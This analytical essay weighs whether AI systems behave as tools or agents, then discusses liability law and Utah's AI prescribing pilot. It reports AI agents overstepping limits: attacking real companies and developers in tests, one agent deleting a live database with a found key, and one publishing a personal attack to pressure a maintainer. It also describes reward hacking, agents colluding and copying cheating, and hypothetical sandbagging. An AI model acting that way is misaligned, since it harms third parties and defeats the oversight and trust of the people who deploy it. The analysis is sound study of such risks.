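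AISI wrote that it had not anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity. The programmer Simon Willison called the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had opened the internet to the agents and disabled their filters. That is easier to say in hindsight, but his reasons were available beforehand, and he was right that attacks of some kind were foreseeable. The invented colleagues were much harder to foresee. But the test requires only rough foresight, so AISI's agents came closer to passing it than AISI's surprise suggests.

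One possible defence of the agent is that it misunderstood its situation. It apparently concluded that the project's developers were part of the exercise, although iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that GitHub, the website where they share their code, was "genuinely real".

AISI was not yet certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional, and described the evidence as mixed. A misunderstanding may therefore explain some of what the agent did, but it would not make the agent's behavior easier for a user to predict.

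Anthropic simulated a testing incident that had involved Mythos 5 and ran two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, through it. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates Anthropic found concerning. They took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result doesn't show what they would do if they believed the people in it were real.

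### Holding back, and copying others

A system could also fail as a tool by doing less than it can. For example, a model might write good code for most projects but worse code for one kind of research, and give its users no sign of the difference.

Unlike a blunt knife, which cuts equally badly no matter why someone is using it, this model would perform better or worse depending on the purpose of the work, even when the work was equally hard.

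An open refusal would be more compatible with being a tool. Some cars will not start until the driver passes a breath test, but the driver knows why, and somebody decided the car should work this way. Users who weren't told they were getting worse work could not foresee it. If the behaviour had also emerged in training without anyone choosing it, the model would do poorly on the last three tests even though it never exceeded its instructions.

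Groups of agents are even harder to predict. After one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems and another confirmed it on the message board, hundreds of agents left other projects to join the attack. OpenAI also reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model involved and found that unauthorised messages between agents stayed about equally common during the run, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply.

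Many of the agents were already looking for a way to cheat before they found the board, so the records cannot show how much of the cheating they copied from one another. The agent that continued because its peers were doing so may be one example of copying. If agents pick up cheating from one another, finding that an agent is honest when tested alone reveals little about how it will behave in a team.

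### What defenders of the tool view can reply

Their first reply is that the testers had removed the safeguards and rewarded the conduct. OpenAI has good evidence for this. During training, its models had sometimes earned rewards by using parts of a system that were off limits, and they did so more often as one training run went on. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often models attack systems outside their authorised target. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the harness and instructions that customers get.

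A factor of 100 is a large improvement, but what it leaves depends on the starting point. Suppose that one agent in ten attacks something it shouldn't:

0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.001

That is one agent in a thousand, so a company that launched 30,000 could still expect about 30 such attacks. OpenAI also says a second model, which reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run it checked.

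This reply explains why the agents misbehaved but does not show that they were behaving as tools when they did. It supports the weaker claim that a model with the right software around it can behave as a tool nearly all the time.

A second reply is that the set-ups were faulty. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people were lumping together different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out, earlier tests by Anthropic and Meta had internet access by accident, and AISI provided it deliberately. In every case, he said, nobody was monitoring them. The reply is strongest for the accidental connections, because a model that attacks a real company after a tester has wrongly connected a practice exercise to the internet may be doing exactly what it was told.

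It works less well for the UK incident. In some runs, AISI's instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without exceeding its task. But in others the agent had everything it needed and still went out of bounds. The choice of model also mattered. Only one of the 10 runs with such actions involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves nine for Mythos 5:

Mythos 5: 9 ÷ 43 runs = 21%

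GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 ÷ 35 runs = 3%

The five other models had none in 44 runs, which suggests that the set-up was not the only cause. It does not prove that these models were better behaved, because some may have been too weak to try anything so elaborate.

Such conduct has also occurred outside tests. Anthropic (2026) describes how a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to get him to change his mind. This is only one case, and somebody had set the agent up and let it publish, but no tester had given it an impossible task.

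The third reply is that the agency lies in the surrounding organisation, as Timaite and Castelle argue. This fits the July incident well, since OpenAI trained the models, set the tasks, disabled the filters and restarted the tests after a warning. No individual chose the attack, but that doesn't undermine the reply, because organisations often do things that none of their members decided on. For example, a bank can overcharge thousands of customers when small errors in different departments combine.

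But placing all the agency in the organisation goes too far. If it were all there, replacing one model with another would make little difference, but at AISI it seems to have made a large one. The reply also meets the fourth test only if the test is loosened to accept a set of arrangements in place of a decision.

The three replies cover the cases to different degrees:

| Case | Safeguards off, conduct rewarded | Faulty set-up | Agency in the organisation |
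|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Largely | Partly: some tasks were impossible, but the limits were clear | Largely |
| UK test | Partly: filters were off | Partly: only some runs had faulty instructions | Partly: models differed under the same organisation |
| Accidental internet connections | Partly: Anthropic's tests lacked the safeguards of its products | Largely | Largely: testers made the connections |
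| Attack on the matplotlib maintainer | Not known | Poorly: it did not happen in a test | Partly: somebody set the agent up and let it publish |

A model that quietly held back effort on an ordinary task would be harder to reconcile with the view that AI is a mere tool than the attacks during testing are, even if it did less damage. Those attacks look like a system pursuing a badly specified task too hard, which better specifications might prevent.

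### Neither ordinary tools nor full agents

Crook, taking a position between Harari's and Margaryan's, holds that such systems are neither ordinary tools nor full agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this description. They disobeyed their instructions and took orders from one another, but they never took up a project unrelated to the task. Even their most elaborate schemes aimed to get a passing score on a test that OpenAI had set.

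They also showed at least the outward signs of everything that Margaryan requires of an agent. They planned several steps ahead and pursued those plans. Some wrote about whether the attack was ethical, and one abandoned an idea when another agent objected. Margaryan could answer that writing about ethics is not the same as reflecting on it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' ethical concerns only rarely limited what they did, which gives her some support. But people also do things they have just admitted are wrong, and we still consider them agents.

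The middle position gives little practical guidance. Mythos 5 and a model that quietly held back might both belong between tool and agent, but they would need different precautions. Tighter limits on internet access would have stopped most of what Mythos 5 did, but would not stop the other model from holding back. A supervisor will learn more from which tests a system fails than from whether it is called a tool or an agent.

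### "Is a tool" and "should be kept a tool"

Margaryan's title describes AI, but her statement in the article that AI "should remain firmly under human control" is a policy. A hammer needs no policy to remain a tool, so hers makes sense only if AI could stop being a tool, or at least stop behaving like one.

How someone describes AI doesn't determine which policy they support. Harari warns that AI could take power away from people, and someone who shares his description might support Margaryan's policy because of that risk. Conversely, someone who is certain that AI is only a tool may see no need for precautions against what it might do unasked.

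Margaryan also argues that how people talk about AI affects how they design and regulate it. This may be a good reason to call AI a tool, but it is not evidence that AI is one. The philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, whom she cites, avoid this problem by arguing that people should *develop* AI systems as intelligent tools. No incident could refute that recommendation, since an agent that attacks the wrong company shows only that its developers have not yet succeeded in making it a tool.

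AISI in effect tries to keep AI agents under human control without assuming that they behave as tools. It now requires staff to justify giving an agent internet access, and it plans to monitor tests as they run. It also says that containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits, a warning that would be unnecessary for an ordinary tool.

The policy has a drawback, however developers implement it. OpenAI points out that complex work requires persistence, and that users often want a model to find unexpected shortcuts. The computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider proposed in 1960 that people should set the goals, form the hypotheses and evaluate the results, while computers do the routine work. A mathematician who followed that division today would have to reject a model's best ideas.

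## Who answers when an AI system causes harm

Nobody at OpenAI decided that its agents should attack Hugging Face, but somebody still had to bear the harm. Ordinary tools seldom raise this problem. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) uses a candle to show how people normally divide responsibility for the things they use. A man who carelessly burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Matthias argues that this division breaks down when machines learn.

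### The responsibility gap

Matthias starts from the principle that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. A machine's manual gives the user control by describing how the machine will behave. The user is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

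One of his examples is an office elevator that uses reinforcement learning to adapt to the traffic, so it keeps changing its own settings. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The building's managers have only used the elevator as intended. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the settings have changed since the elevator left the factory. The delay isn't even a fault in the usual sense, since a program that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

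Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be fairly held responsible for them. He calls this the responsibility gap.

Unlike the elevator, today's language models mostly don't learn during use. The argument still applies to them, because their behaviour is hard to predict too.

### Somebody chose to use it

The obvious reply is that people chose to build the machine and switch it on. They may not have foreseen this particular mistake, but they knew there would be mistakes. A brewery cannot know which of its 200 lorries will crash next year, but it knows some probably will, so it buys insurance.

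Matthias anticipated part of this reply. He accepted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky elevator without a proper warning, but considered that a separate matter from the half-hour delay. He also denied that statistics help, because knowing that 97% of elevators run close to their best doesn't establish who is responsible for a particular failure. He thought society could not manage without learning machines, so a decision to use one is not necessarily reckless.

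These answers work for blame but not for compensation. Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, which lets him conclude that a manufacturer shouldn't have to pay because it doesn't deserve blame. The law often separates the two. If a brewery's driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the brewery has to pay even if it trained him well and nobody blames it. Requiring whoever profits from a risky machine to pay for its accidents would close the gap in compensation, however unpredictable the machine is.

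A gap in blame can remain even when the victim is fully compensated, because a careful company's agent may do something that nobody could have expected. But people shouldn't assume too quickly that nobody is to blame. They can fairly criticise OpenAI, for example, for resuming its tests after the alarm in June.

The gap is widest in criminal law, because many serious offences require intent. Breaking into servers is normally a crime only if done knowingly. When an AI agent breaks in and no person meant it to, there is no obvious culprit, even if a company has to pay for the damage.

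### One case under three models

Suppose a furniture maker uses an AI agent to buy wood. Its instructions limit each order to $50,000. To get a bulk discount, the agent orders $400,000 worth of oak cut to unusual sizes. The sawmill cuts the wood, the furniture maker refuses to take it, and nobody else will pay more than $300,000:

sawmill's loss = $400,000 − $300,000 = $100,000

The law could treat the agent as a defective product, as the furniture maker's representative, or as a legal person with its own assets. The sawmill would have to prove different things under each model, and different parties would pay:

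| The agent as | What the sawmill must prove | Who pays | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product | A defect, damage of a kind the law covers, and a causal link between them | The developer | Nothing under EU rules |
| A representative | That the furniture maker gave it good reason to trust the order | The furniture maker | $100,000 if the order looked normal |
| A legal person | That the agent made a binding contract and broke it | The agent | Whatever the agent owns, up to $100,000 |

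### The agent as a defective product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024; Directive 2024/2853) settles a long argument by classing software as a product. It covers AI systems, whether customers download them or use them online, and treats their developers as manufacturers. The rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

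The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anybody was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A developer can't avoid liability by listing everything that might go wrong.

Few victims could prove a defect if they had to explain a neural network's weights. Once a victim has made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the developer fails to do so. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. The court then presumes it unless the developer proves otherwise.

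The directive also covers cases like Matthias's elevator. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. The European Parliament and Council call liability without fault the "sole means" of fairly sharing the risks of modern technology.

One defence partly reopens the gap, because developers don't have to pay if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge of the time. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant, and member states may remove the defence for particular types of product. The defence may still help AI developers more than kettle makers, because kettles are much easier to inspect. But since the incidents of July 2026, a developer could hardly argue that nobody knew agents might exceed their limits.

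When a faulty model makes a larger product defective, the victim can claim full compensation from the maker of either the model or the product. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer. No contract can take these rights away.

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, complain that the EU's AI Act, which is separate from the directive, doesn't make clear who is liable when a company takes a freely available model, adds a loop and connects it to a live database. The directive answers part of this question. A company that builds an agent counts as its manufacturer, even if the agent is for its own use. If the company sells a product containing a free model from a non-commercial developer, the company, not the developer, is liable for defects in the model.

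Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so the sawmill, as a company, cannot. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. It does not cover purely financial loss, property used only for work, or data used even partly for work.

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 the agent had trouble with a login, found an access key in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage that held the company's live database. Under the new EU rules, a company in this position could not claim for its data, although a family that lost its photographs the same way could claim the cost of recovering them, unless it could restore them from a backup for free.

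The product model therefore offers the least protection in offices, where companies now use agents and where most losses are financial. Victims can still rely on national contract and negligence law, which the directive leaves in place. The furniture maker might have a claim against the developer if their contract promised that the agent would stay within its spending limit.

### The agent as a representative

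When a human buyer overspends, lawyers distinguish between two kinds of authority. Actual authority is what the employer told the buyer to do, and apparent authority is what the employer led outsiders to believe the buyer could do. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, in the Syracuse Journal of Science & Technology Law, applies this distinction to customer service chatbots. Customers can't see a chatbot's instructions, but they see the company's branding and the chatbot's official role, so they may reasonably rely on its answers.

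The sawmill never saw the $50,000 limit either. If the furniture maker gave the agent a company account and had paid for several large orders without complaint, the sawmill had good reason to trust this order, and the furniture maker owes it $100,000. If the furniture maker had told its suppliers about the limit, or if the order was for more oak than it could use in ten years, the sawmill should have checked and would probably lose its claim.

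The agent's disobedience matters much less under this model than when the question was whether the agent behaved as a tool. It matters in a dispute between the furniture maker and the agent's supplier, but the sawmill's claim depends on what the sawmill could reasonably believe.

Contract law has accommodated machines for decades. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites a Connecticut statute under which two parties' electronic agents can make a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or read the terms.

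Employers are also liable for wrongs that their staff commit at work and for their own failure to train or supervise those staff. If the sawmill could not show apparent authority, it might use the second rule and argue that a careful company would have set its payment software to block large orders instead of trusting a written instruction. This case would be harder to win, because courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by carelessness.

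### What courts and legislators have decided

The best-known ruling concerns a small sum. According to Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, Jake Moffatt booked a flight on Air Canada's website after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. When the airline refused a refund, Moffatt took it to a tribunal in British Columbia.

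Air Canada argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website and that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, the tribunal rejected both arguments in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt received about 650 Canadian dollars, plus interest and fees.

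The tribunal in effect took the tool view, which helped the customer. If it had accepted that the chatbot was an independent agent, Moffatt would have had a claim against something with no money. The ruling has limited weight, because the tribunal handles small claims and is not a court. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a post on Barry Sookman's blog, criticises the tribunal's brief reasoning on negligence. It also mentions an American insurer that had to honour a policy renewal issued by its computer, so the result was not entirely new.

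In June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich went further, holding Google directly liable for false AI summaries and calling them "the defendant's own statements". *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources made the connection. Google had argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. Heaton also cites the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who argue that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it.

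In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court reached a different result in January 2026, when it dismissed a claim against a chatbot's developer. Sixth Tone reports that a man named Liang asked the chatbot about a university and it invented a campus. When he produced evidence that it was wrong, it promised him 100,000 yuan ($14,400) in compensation for any mistake and suggested that he sue. Liang sued the developer for nearly 10,000 yuan. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the court held that AI is not a legal subject and cannot act as anyone's agent or representative, so the promise did not bind the developer. For false information in general, Chinese courts now require proof that the provider was at fault.

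The Canadian and Chinese outcomes are easier to reconcile than the reasoning. Moffatt asked an airline's chatbot about the airline's own fares and could reasonably rely on the answer. Few people would think that a chatbot could commit its developer to paying 100,000 yuan for a mistake. A test of apparent authority would probably have left both outcomes unchanged. But if a court took literally the statement that AI cannot represent anyone, the sawmill would have a weak case, even though companies set up purchasing agents to make commitments for them.

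The law firm DLA Piper (2026) knew of no similar American decision by mid-June 2026, but California had already legislated. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), usually called AB 316, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025).

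The sawmill would still have to prove a breach of contract or negligence, because AB 316 does not create a new kind of claim. The furniture maker could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the order or that the sawmill was partly to blame for not phoning to check. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) acknowledges that no defendant was known to have used the forbidden defence successfully, and cites Air Canada's argument as an example of an attempt.

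Business groups objected that the bill might exclude any evidence of how an AI system behaved, including evidence that someone else was at fault. Legislators then amended it to protect arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. This is fair to defendants, but it also lets them use the system's autonomy as a defence again, by arguing that its behaviour was too strange for anyone to foresee. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that courts should not excuse developers just because the exact path to an injury was new or obscure. Likewise, the brewery cannot escape liability merely because its lorry skidded in an unusual way.

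It is also unclear who ultimately bears the loss. A company that compensates a customer may want to recover the money from the developer, and the customer may want to sue the developer directly. A litigator quoted in National Magazine said "the big unanswered question" is whether an AI company owes a duty of care to consumers with whom it has no contract.

### Judging conduct instead of intentions

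Some legal claims require proof of the defendant's state of mind. An American politician who sues for defamation has to show that the author knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. If a language model invents a criminal record for the politician, perhaps nobody had that state of mind. Ayres and Balkin, who teach law at Yale, believe that current AI programs don't have intentions the way humans do. They worry that people could escape liability by using programs that cannot have the state of mind the law requires.

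They propose to solve this with two methods that courts already use for people and companies. One is to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The other is to ignore intentions and judge the people who design, maintain and use the program by an objective standard, usually what a reasonable person would have done. Where the law holds a human to a higher standard, as it does a trustee managing somebody else's money, it would hold a company that uses AI for the job to the same standard. Nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent.

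In the case of the invented criminal record, Ayres and Balkin would compare the model to a badly designed product, not to a careless journalist. The developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable care in choosing training data, testing the model and filtering its output. Someone who publishes the model's answer would have to take reasonable steps to check it. Someone who sets out to get damaging material about a politician, whether or not it is true, would count as acting with malice.

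According to the main argument, the law considers a speaker's state of mind to leave some room for honest mistakes. If speakers could lose a lawsuit over any such mistake, many would keep quiet even when they were right. This reason does not apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and will not be frightened into silence.

Fear of lawsuits can still make the people behind a program too cautious. A developer might make its model refuse to discuss politicians at all. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law does not excuse a malicious lie because the public wanted to hear it. That is true, but it does not address the accurate answers that a nervous developer would also block. Their choice of reasonable care over strict liability is a better answer, because a developer that took sensible precautions would not be liable for every falsehood. It would still face a stricter rule than a newspaper,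 which is not liable for a careless mistake about a politician.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to discuss AI systems in terms of intention. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted in their goals and developed strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. The law firm Jones Walker explains that Gervais and Nay keep this question separate from whether the system is a legal person. A court could treat the conduct as intentional and still hold a human or a company responsible for it.

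### The agent as a legal person

Legal personhood is a formal status that lets an entity hold rights and duties, and it does not require a mind. Companies have it, and so do rivers in some countries. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, distinguishes it from legal agency, the capacity to create rights and duties through one's own actions. A newborn is a legal person but cannot sign a contract. The purchasing agent is nearly the reverse, since its actions can create duties but it has no legal duties of its own.

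In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special status for robots in the long run. Under that status, the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The Commission never proposed the new status, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself recommended clarifying that AI systems have no legal personality.

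The sawmill shows one problem with the idea. If the purchasing agent were a person that had to keep $30,000 in its own account, and nobody else was liable, the sawmill would be left short:

$100,000 − $30,000 = $70,000

Requiring every agent to carry $1 million of insurance would solve this, but an agent doesn't have to be a legal person to be insured. Drivers have to insure their cars, which aren't legal persons either. A law could also make the agent a person but keep the furniture maker liable, just as employers are liable for human staff. The sawmill would then sue the furniture maker, so the agent's new status would make little difference.

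A limited status is most useful when no responsible human can be found. An agent might run on rented servers and pay its own bills long after its creator has disappeared. If such agents had to register and deposit money, a victim could at least claim the deposit. An anonymous creator is unlikely to register an agent voluntarily, so this would work only if banks and suppliers refused to deal with unregistered agents.

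*Governing agentic AI* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) quotes an article by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. For two thousand years, she argues, nonhuman legal persons have acted through human officeholders, whom courts could find, question, punish and replace. Her examples range from Roman corporate bodies to Hindu idols and the waqf, an Islamic endowment. An AI agent can act without a human officeholder, and declaring it a legal person would not supply one. This is a strong objection to relying on personhood alone, though a law could require every registered agent to have a human officeholder.

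Other critics fear that personhood would protect people who should be held responsible. The California Senate Rules Committee quotes a warning by the legal scholar Michael Duffy that those who profit from AI might avoid liability for the harm it does. On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV similarly told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. This objection is convincing against a status that replaces human liability, as in the $30,000 example. It is weaker against one that adds a source of compensation and leaves developers and users as liable as before, although even then people might find it easier to blame the machine.

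Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment, and Utah passed a similar law in 2024. These laws stop an AI agent from becoming a defendant, but they do not determine which human or company should take its place.

One can reject AI personhood without treating AI as a mere tool. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that policymakers should treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. It bases this on the power such systems have, and expressly does not claim that they are persons or have moral status.

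### Which conclusions depend on a will

The sawmill's claim to its $100,000 does not depend on whether the purchasing agent has a will of its own, because product law concerns safety and agency law concerns what the furniture maker led others to believe. The furniture maker would owe the money even if the agent had as much of a will as a human buyer, since employers regularly pay for the acts of human employees. Margaryan and Harari could therefore agree on who should pay while disagreeing about what AI is. Under AB 316, a defendant likewise cannot use an AI system's autonomy as an excuse, even if the system does act autonomously.

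Legal personhood does not depend on having a will, since a river can be a legal person without one. The law could therefore grant or refuse personhood to a program regardless of whether the program wants anything.

Even modest facts about an agent's behaviour can affect the outcome of a case. Højmark and colleagues found that training can give a model an aim its developers did not intend, such as getting a high score from the program that grades it. A court might treat such an aim as a defect without deciding whether the model really wants the high score, and developers who know of the finding will struggle to argue that the resulting behaviour was unforeseeable.

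A court could take $30,000 from an agent to compensate the sawmill whatever the agent is like, but taking the money as punishment makes sense only if the agent chose to do wrong and the loss matters to it. Any rights that people might owe an AI system for its own sake, rather than for the convenience of its users or creditors, also depend on whether it has desires or feelings. Part of Ayres and Balkin's argument depends on this too. If programs came to have a liberty worth protecting, there would be a reason to examine their states of mind, as there is with human speakers. The law could still hold them to reasonable care, as it does human drivers.

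Whether the gap in blame can ever close also depends on whether the AI has a will. When an employee commits fraud on his own initiative and his manager took every sensible precaution, people blame the employee, even if the company repays the victims. If an AI agent did the same, people could blame it if it had a will in the full sense. Otherwise, the victims might be fully repaid and still have nobody to blame.

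## Choosing rules that fit what the system does

Liability law mostly operates after the harm. A regulator, or an organisation about to put an AI system to work, has to decide beforehand what the system may do. Five questions cover most of that decision:

1. What can the system do, including things nobody wants it to do?
2. What may it do before a person has looked?
3. Can people undo its acts, and how quickly?
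4. Who answers for them?
5. Who checks from outside?

The answers affect one another. An organisation can allow more unsupervised action when mistakes are easy to reverse, and it needs more outside checking when its own people profit from the system's success.

Answering the five questions doesn't require deciding whether the system is "really" an agent. A hospital can answer them for both an infusion pump and a newly qualified doctor, and it will end up with very different rules for each. If a system tends to look for ways around its limits, that belongs in the answer to the first question, whether or not it counts as agency.

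A legal definition of an agent could make it harder to choose rules that fit what a system does. Osmond and Jego found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI in major treaties, statutes or regulations. They point out that an advanced model that only writes text takes no actions, while an older, smaller one running in a loop with permission to change a database can do real damage. Some official guidance reserves the word "agentic" for software that coordinates several agents, which would leave out a single agent with the same permissions.

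Osmond and Jego want regulators to look instead at permissions, tools and the code around the model. This is good advice, but they go too far when they write that an agent's instructions and tools strictly limit what it does. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company despite having clear instructions.

### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay $4.99 for a subscription, answer questions about their health and upload photographs of their face in different lighting. The system analyses the photographs and recommends a treatment. Patients check in weekly, and a clinician takes over if the treatment isn't working.

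The system is designed to choose only from approved creams and gels. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the patients the system must turn away or pass to a human, including anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, but this is the company's own figure and doesn't show whether the remaining disagreements were over matters of taste or dangerous mistakes.

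What the system may do unsupervised changes as the pilot goes on. News reports, including ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), describe the stages differently from the state's own account of how it supervises such pilots:

| Stage | News reports | State's account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
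| 2 | The AI prescribes for about 500 patients, and a physician reviews its decisions daily | The AI prescribes, and physicians review its decisions weekly |
| 3 | A physician checks a sample every week | Physicians check at least 10% every month |

The most important difference is what moves the pilot from one stage to the next. The news reports give numbers of patients, but the state requires at least 95% agreement with physicians over hundreds of cases, with no failure to stop when the rules demanded it. Meeting that standard gives better evidence than reaching a set number of patients.

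Utah tightened a similar rule for Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Doctronic's agreement originally allowed lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now requires 250 for each group of medicines. Under the old rule, easy renewals for one condition could have led to lighter supervision for drugs the system had hardly handled. The state also took flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, off the list of eligible drugs.

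The worse a mistake would be, and the harder to undo, the less willing the office is to allow a test. Acne creams suit this rule well because a patient whose skin becomes irritated can stop using them. Utah does not let the system prescribe isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects. The harm would also be harder to undo if the system mistook an early skin cancer for a pimple. After a severe reaction or a critical failure, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to having physicians review everything.

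A licensed physician's name goes on every prescription, and the company must have insurance or enough money to cover claims itself. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to avoid liability for physical harm. In the last stage, the named physician will probably never have seen most of the prescriptions. Blaming that physician for a particular mistake would be unfair if blame requires control, as Matthias argued, but the arrangement guarantees that a patient can find someone accountable.

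Outside checks come from the state, which receives monthly reports, and from independent auditors, who examine records of the system's decisions. Utah's medical board has also been a useful critic. In April it recommended suspending Doctronic's pilot, as Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*. The consumer group Public Citizen supported the board's concerns in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), arguing that a renewal often requires judging whether the patient's condition has changed. In early November a practitioner was still authorising every Doctronic renewal, so Utah had little experience of the stages with lighter review.

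A state can relax only its own rules, not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether Nolla's system counts as a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it needed Food and Drug Administration approval first.

Utah is now drafting legislation based on its experience. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law, published on 24 November, that sorts medical AI by what it does before a clinician decides. An "assistive" system only makes suggestions, a "directive" system acts first under a written protocol, and an "integrated autonomous" system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. The last two kinds could operate only under a temporary agreement like Nolla's.

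Under the draft, review is meaningful only if a clinician evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches the patient, and has the power to change it. This excludes checking a sample, checking afterwards, and review by someone with too many cases to think about each one. By this definition, nobody meaningfully reviews most of Nolla's prescriptions after the first stage. That may be acceptable for acne cream, but a company couldn't call it supervision under the draft.

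### What a hundred patients can show

Suppose the system makes a dangerous mistake for one patient in a thousand. The chance that the first 100 patients include no such case is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

The first stage would therefore miss the problem nine times out of ten. The pilot would need about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing it once. A hundred closely watched patients are enough to reveal common faults but not rare ones.

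Later sampling has a similar weakness. If physicians check a random 10% of prescriptions, and five dangerous mistakes occur in a month, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Complaints improve these odds because Utah requires a full review of any reported harm. Physicians could also check unusual cases more often than routine ones.

Graduated supervision also assumes that a system will behave the same way when supervision becomes lighter. That assumption is safe for a program that picks among skin creams but risky for a general-purpose agent. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested was honest mainly when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A system like that could do well in the first stage because a physician was marking its work. At every stage, its supervisor needs checks that the system cannot predict.

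### Keeping AI a tool by design

Some researchers would avoid these difficulties by building AI that never acts. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), using Google Maps as his example. The program calculates a good route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive. Karnofsky argued that people worried about dangerous AI had overlooked this "tool AI", which could be just as clever but would leave any action to its user.

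The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would be faster than tools, which have to wait for somebody to approve each step, and better at finding answers. A system that can choose what to look up, which experiment to run or where to spend its computing time would learn more than one that takes whatever it is given. If Gwern is right, a company that sells only tools will lose even customers who only want advice.

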